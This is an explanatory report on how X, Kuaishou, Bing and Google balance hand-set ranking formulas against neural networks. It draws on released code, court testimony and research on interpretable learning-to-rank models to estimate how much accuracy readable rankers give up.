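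Transformers update each item's embedding by mixing in information from other items, a step called attention. X blocks attention between candidate posts, so a post's score depends only on that post and the viewer's history, not on the other posts in the batch. X can therefore reuse scores when someone refreshes the feed, and an engineer investigating a post can score it by itself. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted study of the code that X released in August 2026, found that X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes.

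For each candidate, the network predicts the probability of each action, and X computes

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The table applies four of the August weights to two posts with invented probabilities. The real formula had about 60 terms.

| Action | Weight | Post R: probability | Post R: points | Post S: probability | Post S: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
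| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.147 | | 0.243 |

Post S wins, mostly because the viewer is more likely to like it and reply to it. An engineer can see this by subtraction, as with the toy scorer. But subtraction can't explain why this viewer's predicted chance of replying is 3%, because the transformer produces that number.

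*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the predicted behavior of one viewer and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect. In the table, the risk of a report lowers post S's score by less than half of what likes add to it.

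### What X still sets by hand

X (2026) wrote in its notes for the May 2026 release that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", repeating a claim from its January notes. The claim is wrong about the ranking system as a whole, but it fits the published code fairly well as a description of the transformer's inputs. The transformer learns from a history of events, without the thousands of features that Twitter used in 2023.

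The weighted sum has the same form as in 2023, and people still choose what to weight. The author of the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that it was gone, then found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions. Several adjustments follow the sum. X multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625, a third by 0.4375, and so on toward a minimum of 0.25. These figures fit the formula

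multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher. X also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. If a stranger wrote post S, its score drops to 0.182, still above post R's 0.147. If it is also that author's second post, it drops to 0.114 and falls behind.

X's design makes the author rule necessary. The transformer scores each post without seeing the others, so its scores can't reflect that one author wrote five of the top ten. X could have let the network compare candidates, but then each score would depend on the other posts in the batch and would be harder to reuse.

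The lower score for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow is different, because the transformer already predicts how the viewer will respond to each of those posts. X's engineers lower the score anyway, so they either distrust the predictions or want the feed to contain more from followed accounts than the predictions alone would produce. Filters serve a third purpose, which is to exclude some posts completely. Someone who mutes a word expects never to see it, and a network that only made posts containing it very unlikely to appear would still sometimes show one.

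Other rules use the relationship between two people. If the viewer and the author follow each other, X raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for the author's original posts. This is a hand-built signal, even if it never enters the transformer, because the input is readable and engineers chose how much it should count. Overall, X's system is a mixed design with an unusually large neural part.

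X has kept adjusting the readable part. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the releases, the X user Mick tracked the weight for clicking "not interested" on a post. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 by about the start of December. The first two changes were increases of exactly 10%, which suggests that somebody set the weight by hand rather than fitting it to data.

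X also added rules to deal with posts that fish for replies. According to Mick, X's spam checker labels such posts, and the ranking code can then ignore their predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule is active. The transformer may have correctly predicted that people would reply to these posts, but X's engineers decided that those replies shouldn't count.

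More accurate predictions would not solve that kind of problem. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. A better network might predict angry replies more accurately and, with the same weights, show people even more of what angers them. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for leaving out how long people look at a post, because people often stare at things they would never choose to see. By August 2026, X was giving each predicted second of viewing a small positive weight.

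### What outsiders could learn from each release

| Release | Action weights | Trained ranking model | Rules and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published in a separate file | None | Many, but few of the safety classifiers |
| January 2026 | Names of actions, no values | None | Main filters and adjustments |
| May 2026 | More actions, no live values | Small demonstration model | Added content checks and ad placement |
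| August 2026 | Live values | Live model still private | Added visibility rules, some with cutoffs removed |

Outsiders learned a lot from the 2023 release about which facts the ranker used. For example, the ranker considered a user's reputation and boosted posts from paying subscribers. But outsiders couldn't run it, because Twitter kept the trained models and the data private to protect its users. Narayanan concluded that nobody could use the code to explain why a particular person had seen a particular tweet.

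The January 2026 code described a simpler system but gave outsiders fewer numbers to study. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that Musk had promised monthly updates, but X's notes list the next one on May 15. That release included a small trained model with two transformer layers, which let people run retrieval and ranking on their own computers. They could see how the parts fit together, but the small model's scores are a poor guide to what the live model would do.

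Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist in Hamburg, argued that the transformer-based code was less transparent than it looked. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he said that earlier versions had directly revealed preferences for certain accounts and political posts. Others can find a special rule for one account in the code, but if a transformer learns to favor that account from users' behavior, the preference is spread across the model's weights.

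On August 13, X published far more. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian security site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, identifies the live action weights as the main addition. The codebase grew by a factor of 10 to 15, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that shows people any labels limiting the reach of their posts. The company said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the system was fair, as quoted in Hutchinson (2026), *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*.

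The release still left out the live transformer's trained weights, the instructions given to Grox, and the advertising auction, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to release the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matched the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

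By the end of 2026, outsiders therefore knew more about what X rewards than they ever had about what Twitter rewarded, but less about how the ranker makes its predictions. They also had little evidence on whether the new ranker was better. In its January and May notes, X said that dropping engineered features had greatly simplified its data pipelines, but it reported no test of the new system against the old one.

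### OneRec

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published the kind of test that X's notes lack. Its OneRec system, introduced in 2025, goes further than X's by replacing the cascade with a single model that chooses videos directly, so no low-compute early stage can discard a good video before the main model evaluates it.

OneRec does this by generating recommendations much as a language model generates text. It gives every video a short code with three parts, from coarse to fine, so that similar videos tend to share the first part. If each part had 1,000 possible values, the codes could distinguish a billion videos. A transformer reads the viewer's history and generates the code of a video to show next, one part at a time. It keeps several promising partial codes at each step and ends up with a list of videos.

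Copying past behavior would teach the model to repeat whatever the old system had shown. Kuaishou therefore adds a second stage of training, in which a separate reward model scores the generated videos and OneRec learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The reward model, also a neural network, learns how to combine the predicted likes, viewing time and other responses for each viewer. X still combines such predictions using its public list of weights.

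In live experiments, OneRec increased the time people spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54% and in its lighter version by 1.24%, according to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). For someone who uses the main app for an hour a day, the first increase is about 19 seconds a day. Gains of this size matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, though time spent is a doubtful measure of whether people like what they see. OneRec was handling about a quarter of the company's requests.

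Kuaishou reported that OneRec cost only 10.6% as much to operate as the old pipeline, even though its model did about ten times as much computation. The old system used more than half of its serving resources to store data and move it between stages. Its ranking model also used only about 11% of its chips' theoretical capacity when serving users, while OneRec used about 29%. A second version of OneRec, released in August 2025, cut total computation by 94%, mainly by using less of it to encode the viewer's history.

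These results weaken the assumption that a large neural ranker must cost more than a system with many small parts, but the figures are the company's own, and the old pipeline may have been unusually wasteful. Engineered features can also still help. The Chinese delivery company Meituan found that its generative ranker got worse without some of them.

OneRec also changes how engineers adjust the ranking. Kuaishou's engineers can add a reward for a particular goal, such as showing fewer videos from content farms, but they have to train the model with that reward and then measure the effect. An engineer at X can multiply a score by 0.75 and calculate beforehand which posts will move.

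### Why Bing relies on machine learning

Bing's engineers had argued for learned ranking long before these feeds existed, partly because human raters can grade only a tiny part of the web. A ranker has to extend their judgments to pages and queries they never saw. Frédéric Dubut, who worked on Bing's ranking, said in 2018 that the team wanted an algorithm to order pages as people following Bing's guidelines would. Search Engine Roundtable quotes him as saying that modern machine learning was "very good at generalizing" in this way.

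Microsoft also found a way to train rankers for the quality of the whole list. The company's *Machine Learning for Industry* describes the method, LambdaRank. For each pair of results, it calculates how much nDCG would change if they swapped places. The larger the change, the more strongly it pushes one up and the other down. Suppose the only relevant page is in fifth place, where it earns 0.39. Swapping it with the first result would raise nDCG by 0.61, but swapping it with the fourth would add only 0.04. Training therefore concentrates on getting good pages to the top, where people will see them. An engineer adjusting curves by hand would struggle to make so many comparisons across thousands of queries.

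Another reason was that engineers could improve a learned ranking faster. Bing (2012) described a system that let its engineers submit hundreds of ranking experiments in parallel and train new models easily, so many people could contribute improvements. Learned weights can also follow changes in the web. According to Search Engine Land's *Why machine learning and understanding searcher intent is so important to search*, Fabrice Canel of Microsoft explained that the importance of a page's title, for example, keeps changing as pages and users' intentions change. The weight can also depend on the query, an interaction that a simple sum leaves out.

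Bing's ranker was still not end-to-end. In January 2019, Bing's representatives guessed that machine learning made up more than 90% of core ranking. In March, Dubut said that the model had hundreds or even thousands of features. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Hundreds Or Thousands Of Features In Their Search Ranking Models* (2019) quotes him as saying that much of the ranking team's work was to engineer new features and retire those with almost no effect. The 90% therefore probably referred to a learned combination of signals that people had designed. Microsoft had also moved from neural networks to decision trees for some of its ranking work, because trees trained faster and handled features on very different scales better.

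Bing's experience supports letting a machine choose the weights of ranking signals, but provides little evidence about letting it replace the signals. It also supports part of what Google's Hyung-Jin Kim said about his competitor. Canel said that nobody at Bing really knew the weights of individual signals, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Does Not Know Its Ranking Signal Weights* (2020). Dubut had said in February 2019 that relatively few people at Bing truly understood how core ranking worked. Search Engine Roundtable reported his remark, but added that Google had implied much the same about its own algorithm.

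## The case for neural components inside a readable system

At Bing, a learned model combined the signals, so nobody really knew how much each one counted. When Google adopted neural networks for ranking, it used them to produce some of the signals but still combined the signals into a score with a formula that engineers could read. Supporters of this mixed design hope to gain most of a network's understanding of language while making its mistakes less damaging and easier to locate.

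From 2004 to 2014, Google used little machine learning in search because of what Pandu Nayak called a "deeply philosophical position" that its engineers should understand in detail how their systems worked (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). In 2015, Google began to use neural networks in ranking and had to decide how much to let them do.

### How a sum can limit a network

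Suppose the engineers behind the toy scorer add a network that reads the query and the page and produces a relevance score n between 0 and 1. They give it a weight of 2:

score = 3 log(anchors) + log(body) + log(clicks) + 2n

Without the network, page P beats page Q by 8 points to 7. If the network scores P at 0.3 and Q at 0.9, and its weight is 2, the totals become 8.6 and 8.8, and Q moves ahead. An engineer can see that the network gave Q 1.2 points more than P, and that this decided the order. The engineer may not know why the network scored Q higher, but can work out the limit of its effect. It can add at most 2 points to any page, so it can never reverse a lead of more than 2 points, however strange the query. Engineers can also set its weight to 0 to restore the old ranking.

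The same limit blocks good corrections when the older signals are badly wrong, which is when the network is most useful. If bought links give a spam page a lead of 2.5 points, the network can't put a better page above it, even if it scores the spam page 0 and the better page 1. A weight of 3 would solve this, but would also let the network's errors overturn larger leads.

Engineers can also restrict which pages the network scores. If it can reorder only the top 30 results, it can't promote the page in 31st place. But the first page of results shows about ten, and a network with enough weight in the ranking could put any ten of the 30 there, which allows about 30 million different sets.

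### RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed

Google launched its first neural ranking model, RankBrain, in 2015. It estimates how relevant a page is to a query, and can apply what it learned about one query to another. If people who searched for "used cars" liked a page, and "second-hand cars" has a nearby embedding, RankBrain can score the page highly for the second query too. Nayak called it the biggest single improvement to search quality he could remember.

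Google trained RankBrain on clicks and queries from all the languages and places it served, then trained it further on human raters' grades. Under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak agreed that RankBrain may adjust the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results, partly because running it on hundreds would take too much computation.

Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, told Bloomberg in October 2015 that RankBrain had become the third most important of Google's hundreds of signals within a few months. About 15% of each day's queries were new to Google, and RankBrain helped to interpret them. Bloomberg also described a test in which search engineers looked at some pages and guessed which Google would rank on top. They were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain 80%. The test measured agreement with Google's own ranking, so RankBrain's higher score doesn't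 show that it improved search results.

Google had insisted for a decade on understanding its ranking signals, but it did not fully understand RankBrain, an important one. Paul Haahr, a senior ranking engineer at Google, told a search marketing conference in March 2016 that the team understood how RankBrain worked, but not so well what it was doing.

RankBrain ignores the order of the words in a query. DeepRank, which Google built from BERT, takes the order into account. In Nayak's example, someone searched for "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google's older system returned a good page about filling prescriptions, but the page didn't address the "for someone" part of the query. With DeepRank, Google returned a page about whether a friend or relative can pick up a patient's prescription. Nayak said that no single change since RankBrain had improved search more than DeepRank.

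RankEmbed works mainly at the start of the cascade. It is a bi-encoder that retrieves the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Nayak testified that it adds a few pages to those the ordinary index finds. It can therefore find some pages that word matching would miss.

| Model | What it adds | Where it acts | Click and query data used, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankBrain | Links between similar queries | Top 20 to 30 results | A few months' worth |
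| DeepRank | Understanding of word order and context | The smaller set left after the first stages | A little over half of RankBrain's amount |
| RankEmbed | Pages with embeddings near the query's | Retrieval and ranking | A small percentage of DeepRank's amount |

Nayak seems to have given two different accounts of RankEmbed. In 2023 he testified that it was particularly helpful for rare queries. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice notes of his January 2025 call, it is extremely fast and good on common queries but "can perform poorly for tail queries" (rare ones). Both accounts could be true if other signals correct RankEmbed's mistakes. If it finds one excellent page and four irrelevant ones for a rare query, the other signals can push the four down, so the searcher sees only the excellent page. A system that used RankEmbed alone would show all five. If this is the explanation,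 it is a good argument for a mixed design.

The older signals also contain facts that a neural network may lack. Google staff noted in a 2019 presentation that BERT did not replace "big memorization systems" such as Navboost, the table of past clicks. In an example from a 2014 internal newsletter, people who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer wanted a publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. Knowledge of English isn't enough to tell which one a person means, but counting clicks separately for phones and desktops helps. But phone users' clicks favored a pub in Rochester, New York, which was of little use to people elsewhere.

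### "Still a black box"

Judge Amit Mehta asked Nayak how the models worked together and whether one replaced another. Nayak said that Google fed their outputs into a ranking function that its engineers understood, as signals to balance against each other and against others such as page quality. Because Google did not turn over the whole ranking to the models, he said, it kept "a modicum of control".

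A government lawyer then showed him a slide from a 2019 internal presentation. Google staff had asked on the slide whether they were turning ranking over entirely to deep learning. They answered no and gave the reason as "Still a black box, various protections to limit model." The slide is fairly strong evidence of what Google's engineers thought, because it dates from the year before the government filed its suit.

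Nayak agreed with the slide. He told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it would be risky for Google, or anyone else, to make such a system the "end-to-end top level function", because it would be very hard to control. He did not describe the protections, so they may or may not resemble the limits in the toy example.

Putting a network inside a readable formula doesn't make the network readable. When the lawyer asked what DeepRank had learned, Nayak was confident that it had learned something about language and something about the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" on either. If DeepRank puts the wrong page first, engineers can reduce its weight, but this also reduces its influence on the queries it handles well. They could instead retrain it or write a rule for the one bad result.

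The arrangement works best when a network makes one small decision. In 2021, Google introduced MUM, a language model with about a thousand times as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as BERT. Among other uses, Google runs it in the classifier that detects when to show the suicide help box. The classifier must exclude queries such as "Suicide Girls", which Nayak said was a band. He testified that MUM let Google double the feature's coverage in seven languages.

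Engineers can still choose the threshold for showing the box, and a wrong estimate from the network can't reorder the other results. But they need to know how many people in crisis the classifier misses, and Nayak gave no figure for that.

### Splitting a neural score into parts

Google has also tried to make neural scores easier to read. According to the U.S. Department of Justice notes, Nayak said Google had found it could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling its traditional ones, and that combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones gave better results. In the other call, Hyung-Jin Kim described eDeepRank, a system meant to make signals from language models more transparent by splitting them into components. Kim didn't know much about the details, according to the notes.

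Neither engineer explained the method, but the toy scorer suggests why a combination might help. If only one site has linked to a new page, its log(anchors) is 0. A network might predict from the page's content that pages like it usually attract 100 links, which would give a value of 2. If the engineers average the two values, the page gets 1, worth 3 points after weighting. A good new page can then score points before many sites link to it. If the page is spam that looks respectable, an engineer can see that the 3 points came from predicted links that never arrived.

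The engineer now has a number in familiar units to compare with a measurement, but how the network arrived at 100 is still unclear. DeepRank's success with the pharmacy query also depended on the relationship between "medicine" and "for someone", which isn't a matter of links, word counts or clicks. A version of DeepRank made only of these familiar components might lose that ability. If Google added a component for everything else, it could be as hard to read as the original score.

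The notes include no figures for the improvement and leave unclear whether the combination beat the traditional signals, the original DeepRank or both. The finding is encouraging for mixed designs, but outsiders can't tell how much of DeepRank's quality survived or how readable the parts were.

### How the limits can loosen

Several networks can have a large combined influence even if each one's influence is limited. Three networks that can each add 2 points to a page can together reverse any lead of less than 6. Networks are also less useful as checks on each other if they make the same mistakes. Google trained RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed partly on clicks and queries, so fake clicks might distort the scores from all three. Nayak told Allan that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users. Training on raters' grades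 should reduce this risk, though the three models share that source of data too.

One network can also take over the work of another. On the 2019 slide, Google staff described RankBrain and DeepRank as having "complementary strengths". RankBrain was trained on more data about what people wanted from rare queries, while DeepRank's strength was language understanding. By 2023, according to Nayak, they were becoming less complementary as DeepRank took on more of RankBrain's capability. This doesn't necessarily increase the total influence of neural models, but it would make Google more dependent on DeepRank.

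Some limits exist only because neural models need so much computation. This was part of the reason Google restricted RankBrain to 20 or 30 results, and Nayak testified that it was very difficult to run models as large as MUM on Google's volume of queries in under a second. As chips and software improve, such limits disappear unless engineers keep them for the sake of control.

Engineers can also keep the readable formula and use neural networks to compute its inputs. If they replaced the toy scorer's link count with a network's estimate of a page's reputation, and its word count with an estimate of relevance, the score would still be a short sum. They could still see which term put a page on top, but could no longer check that term by counting links or words. X's feed is close to this design, since people set the weights and a transformer supplies the predictions.

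Nayak's remarks suggest that Google does not need a readable formula just to rank results well. He told Allan that a competitor could use deep learning to approximate Google's ranking closely without obtaining its signals, though this claim also suited Google's case in court. Even if he was right, a network that copies the ranking on ordinary queries might not copy it on unusual ones, and engineers couldn't repair it the way they can repair a readable formula.

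### Google Search since 2025

The rethinking of search that Nayak mentioned in January 2025 covered retrieval, ranking and the display of results. The clearest changes since then have been in AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen available worldwide in AI Mode on November 12, 2026.

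Google still describes this as a mixed design. In January 2026, Robby Stein of Google said the company had integrated "all of the core search kind of signals" into its AI features, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026). Google says AI Overviews use a customized version of Gemini that works alongside its existing ranking and quality systems. On May 15, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners that explains the arrangement in more detail.

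When a person asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the model writes related queries, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google calls this query fan-out. The core ranking systems retrieve pages from the index, and Google's systems use information from those pages to generate an answer with links.

Here the language model works before and after the older ranking system, so a limit on neural signals inside that system doesn't cover either step. For example, a page about killing weeds with vinegar might rank 40th for the person's own question but second for "remove weeds without chemicals". By writing the second query, the model can bring the page into the answer without changing any page's score. Engineers can read that query, so this step is easier to trace than a list of numbers inside a network. They will find it harder to learn why the model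 then used one retrieved page and ignored another. Petrarca (2026), in *Google's New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages*, reports that Google's traditional ranking systems and quality signals still influence which sites appear, but doesn't give a measure of how much.

These statements are about the AI features and are little evidence of how far language models have changed the ranking of ordinary links. Google's researchers are also working on designs that would remove more of the old structure. In *Google Now Has The Math To Rank Without An Index*, Forrester (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper as the end of five years of research toward a model that ranks by generating results, much as Kuaishou's OneRec generates recommendations. The paper is not evidence that Google uses such a model in Search.

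Regulators have begun to ask Google for explanations. In a February submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Google (2026) argued that it already tells publishers a great deal about ranking, and cited its more than 180 pages of guidelines for raters. Google trains its neural models partly on those raters' grades, so the guidelines describe some of what the models should learn to reward, but they can't show what a model learned.

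In August, the CMA (2026) published a rule that requires Google to give at least 30 business days' notice of changes if publishers could act to avoid or reduce the effect on their ranking. For other changes that may shift rankings significantly, Google must give at least 15 business days' notice, but only if it "can explain both what is changing and why". *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November Google opened a website about its ranking systems and promised advance notice of updates, starting with one in December.

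Because of the CMA's condition, a ranker's readability matters to publishers as well as engineers. If Google raised the weight on links, it could explain the change and would have to announce it. But if it retrained a network and many sites fell in the rankings for reasons its engineers couldn't identify, the 15-day requirement would not seem to apply.

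## How much ranking quality readable models give up

A company that can read its ranking formula can explain changes to it more easily, but its users may get worse results. In 2008, Google's best learned model was about as good as its hand-tuned formula, so using a readable formula seemed to sacrifice little ranking quality. Machine learning has improved a great deal since then, and so have methods for training readable models. Researchers measure the loss in quality by training two rankers on the same data, one that can take any form and one restricted to a form that people can follow.

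### Scoring three results

Most of these comparisons use nDCG, which gives a ranker more credit for good pages near the top. Suppose human raters gave three pages grades of 3, 2 and 0. A ranker puts the page with grade 2 first, the page with grade 3 second and the useless page last. The divisor log₂(rank + 1) is 1 for the first result, 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third, so the list earns

2/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.89

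The best possible order scores 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26, so the ranker's nDCG is 3.89 / 4.26, or 0.91. If it had put the useless page first, followed by the pages with grades 3 and 2, its nDCG would have been 0.68.

Researchers often count only the first ten results, written nDCG@10, and multiply the score by 100. Some also replace each grade with 2^grade − 1, so an excellent page counts for much more than a fairly good one. The three grades then become 7, 3 and 0, and the first list scores 0.83 instead of 0.91. Because of such choices, scores from different papers may not be comparable, though those from the same paper usually are.

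Small differences in nDCG can matter to a business. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Ramanathan et al., 2020) reported that rankers whose nDCG differed by as little as 0.7% produced measurably different numbers of bookings.

### One curve per signal

The toy scorer is a simple additive model. It turns each signal into a number of points and adds up the points. Its curves are logarithms because a person chose them, but a training procedure can choose the curves instead:

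score = f₁(anchors) + f₂(body) + f₃(clicks)

Each f can have any shape. If pages that repeat a word 500 times are usually spam, f₂ can rise for the first 20 repetitions and then fall. An engineer can plot the three curves and still find out by subtraction why one page ranked above another.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, built rankers of this kind at Google, using a small neural network for each curve. Neural networks are usually hard to read because they mix many inputs, but each of these takes in one number and outputs one number, so it can be plotted as a line on a graph.

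On Web30K, a public Microsoft data set with about 31,000 queries and 136 signals for each pair of query and page, the additive ranker had an nDCG@10 of 45.1, compared with 47.3 for an ordinary neural network that could combine the signals freely. Making the ranker readable therefore lowered the score by 2.2 points, or about 5%, which is several times the difference that Airbnb could detect in its bookings.

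The training goal mattered even more. When the team trained the additive model to predict each page's grade instead of to order the whole list well, it scored only 36.5, a loss of 8.6 points. That is almost four times the loss from readability. A company that compared a poorly trained readable model with a well-trained network would greatly overestimate the loss from readability.

Zhuang and colleagues also used data from Google's store for browser extensions to test a model in which a user's region, language settings and path through the store change the weight of each curve. This raised nDCG@10 from 38.9 to 42.8. The model is only slightly harder to follow, because an engineer can look up the weights for each region in a table.

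In another test, they replaced each learned curve with five straight segments, which an engineer could write down or edit by hand. This lowered the score on Web30K by another 0.9 points and made the ranker about 23 times faster. The score on a Yahoo data set did not change. The simplified curves fitted worst at unusual values of a signal, where there were few training examples. Some of the best pages may have such values, which could explain why the score fell on Web30K but not on the Yahoo data.

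The researchers also fed the outputs of the readable model's curves into an ordinary neural network, which scored 48.2, about a point better than the network that used the original signals.

### Adding a few pairs of signals

A ranker with one curve per signal can't learn that clicks should count for more on some pages than on others. *ILMART* (Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues, 2022) allows a small number of such interactions by restricting the decision trees in LambdaMART.

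Training has three steps. The first builds trees that each use only one signal, and the trees for each signal add up to a curve. The second builds very small trees that each use two signals, selects the pairs that help most, and discards the trees. The third adds new trees that each use only one of the selected pairs. The trees for each pair add up to a grid of numbers, which an engineer can view as a heat map.

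| Data set | nDCG@10 with curves only | nDCG@10 with curves and pairs | Signals used | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | 47.1 | 49.6 | 79 of 136 | 46 |
| Yahoo | 77.2 | 77.6 | 153 of 699 | 48 |
| Istella-S | 72.4 | 74.0 | 106 of 220 | 50 |

On Web30K, an unrestricted LambdaMART scored close to 52. The model with curves alone was therefore about 10% worse, and 46 pairs made up roughly half of the difference. The 79 signals form 3,081 possible pairs, so the ranker needed only a few of them, and the first few it added helped most. (Lucchese and colleagues used the version of nDCG with 2^grade − 1 and gave a perfect score to queries with no relevant pages, so their figures may not be comparable with those from Google.)

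On the Yahoo data, adding pairs of signals hardly helped, possibly because engineers had already built the useful interactions into the signals. BM25, for example, combines information about the query, the page and the rest of the collection in one number, so a ranker that receives it as a signal doesn't have to learn that combination.

The Web30K model consists of 79 curves and 46 heat maps. Nobody could keep all 125 in mind, but an engineer who wants to know why one page ranked above another can list the difference in points between the two pages on each one and start with the largest. With unrestricted trees, a single output may depend on a dozen signals, so the engineer can't make such a list.

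### Forcing a signal to work in one direction

Sometimes engineers don't need to see the whole formula, but want a guarantee that, for example, better quality never lowers a page's score. A lattice model can provide one. It stores a score for every combination of the lowest and highest values of its signals, and fills in the values between them by interpolation. Here is an invented lattice for two signals that run from 0 to 1:

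| | Relevance 0 | Relevance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Quality 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

A page halfway along both scales scores 0.375, the average of the four numbers. Raising quality from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 points to an irrelevant page and 0.7 to a relevant one, so the model includes an interaction between quality and relevance. Training can guarantee that higher quality never lowers a page's score just by keeping each number in the bottom row at least as high as the one above it.

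*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) found in its case studies that lattices with such guarantees were about as accurate as random forests, which average many unrestricted decision trees. A lattice with these guarantees can still be hard to read, because each new signal doubles the size of its table. Ten signals need 1,024 numbers, and twenty need more than a million.

A guarantee about how a ranker behaves also has to match what its users prefer. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes how Airbnb turned to neural networks after its gains from decision trees leveled off. The company's engineers then noticed that guests tended to book places that cost less than the median search result. They thought a guarantee based on price would be safe because they assumed that guests would prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical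 places, but they couldn't tell whether the network had learned this.

They first took price out of the network and gave it a term of its own:

score = network output − tanh(w × P + b)

Here P is the natural log of (1 + price) / (1 + median price), and tanh is an S-shaped curve. The trained values were w = 0.33 and b = −0.9. If the median price is $100, a place that costs $200 gets 0.13 points less than one that costs $100, whatever the city, season or group size. Anyone could now read the effect of price off a graph. In a live test, the average price of the results fell 5.7%, but bookings fell 1.5%.

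Haldar and colleagues suspected that price needed to interact with other signals. They considered lattices, which would have allowed this, but moving their whole system over would have been a big job. Instead, they put price back into the network and squared the weights along its path. A squared weight can't be negative, so a higher price could still only lower the score. Bookings fell by 1.6%. In a third version, they dropped the guarantee and rewarded the network during training for ranking the cheaper of two places higher. They made this reward as strong as they could without lowering nDCG on past searches, but bookings still fell by 0.67%.

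The test on past searches had not shown the harm because it only reordered places that the old ranker had put near the top, while the live ranker could also bring up cheap places from the rest of the inventory. Public benchmarks like Web30K also use fixed lists of pages, so they may not show some of the effects of a new ranker.

The engineers eventually took individual searches, varied the price of each listing while holding everything else constant, and plotted the original network's scores. The network had already learned to score cheaper listings higher. The gap between the prices shown and the prices booked was much wider in less popular cities, and the network seemed to have learned a balance of price and quality that suited the most popular ones. The engineers then built a new network that computes an embedding of the ideal listing for each guest and search, and ranks listings by their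 distance from it. Bookings rose by 0.6%, and the average price fell by 2.3% even though the engineers had added nothing to lower it. For the best listings, the score now peaked at a particular price instead of always falling as the price rose.

These tests are better evidence of how much a false assumption hurts ranking than of how much readability does. A hand-built formula with the same price rule would probably also have lost bookings. The rule seemed obviously right, and the engineers did not discover it was wrong by reading it.

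### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is a myth

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that accurate models have to be hard to understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data in which each column means something to a person, such as age or number of past arrests.

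One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learned list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS. This comparison is weak evidence about complex models, because Rudin suspects COMPAS is a fairly simple formula that its owner keeps secret. The stronger evidence is that complicated machine-learning models also do not predict arrests noticeably better than simple ones.

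To explain why this might be common, Rudin points out that many models that work differently will fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. Rudin calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. Rudin presents this as a plausible theory, and adds that finding the simple model can take a lot of computation.

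Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed data set, because engineers can use what they learn from a readable model to improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the records and reprocessing the data. Similarly, at Airbnb, a comparison of cities helped more than any of the price rules. But the engineers learned this while working with an unreadable network, so understanding the data doesn't always require a readable model.

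Web30K is a fair test of Rudin's claim because its columns have clear meanings, such as PageRank and the number of clicks. Readable rankers still scored 5% to 10% below unrestricted ones. The amount of data may be part of the reason. Web30K has more than two million graded pairs for training, enough to rule out many models that a few thousand court records could not. The arrests that models predict from court records also depend on events no model can foresee, so no method can predict them very accurately. Rudin could reply that a company isn't limited to Microsoft's 136 signals and could use a readable ranker to find better ones. That might narrow the gap, but the benchmark can't test whether it would.

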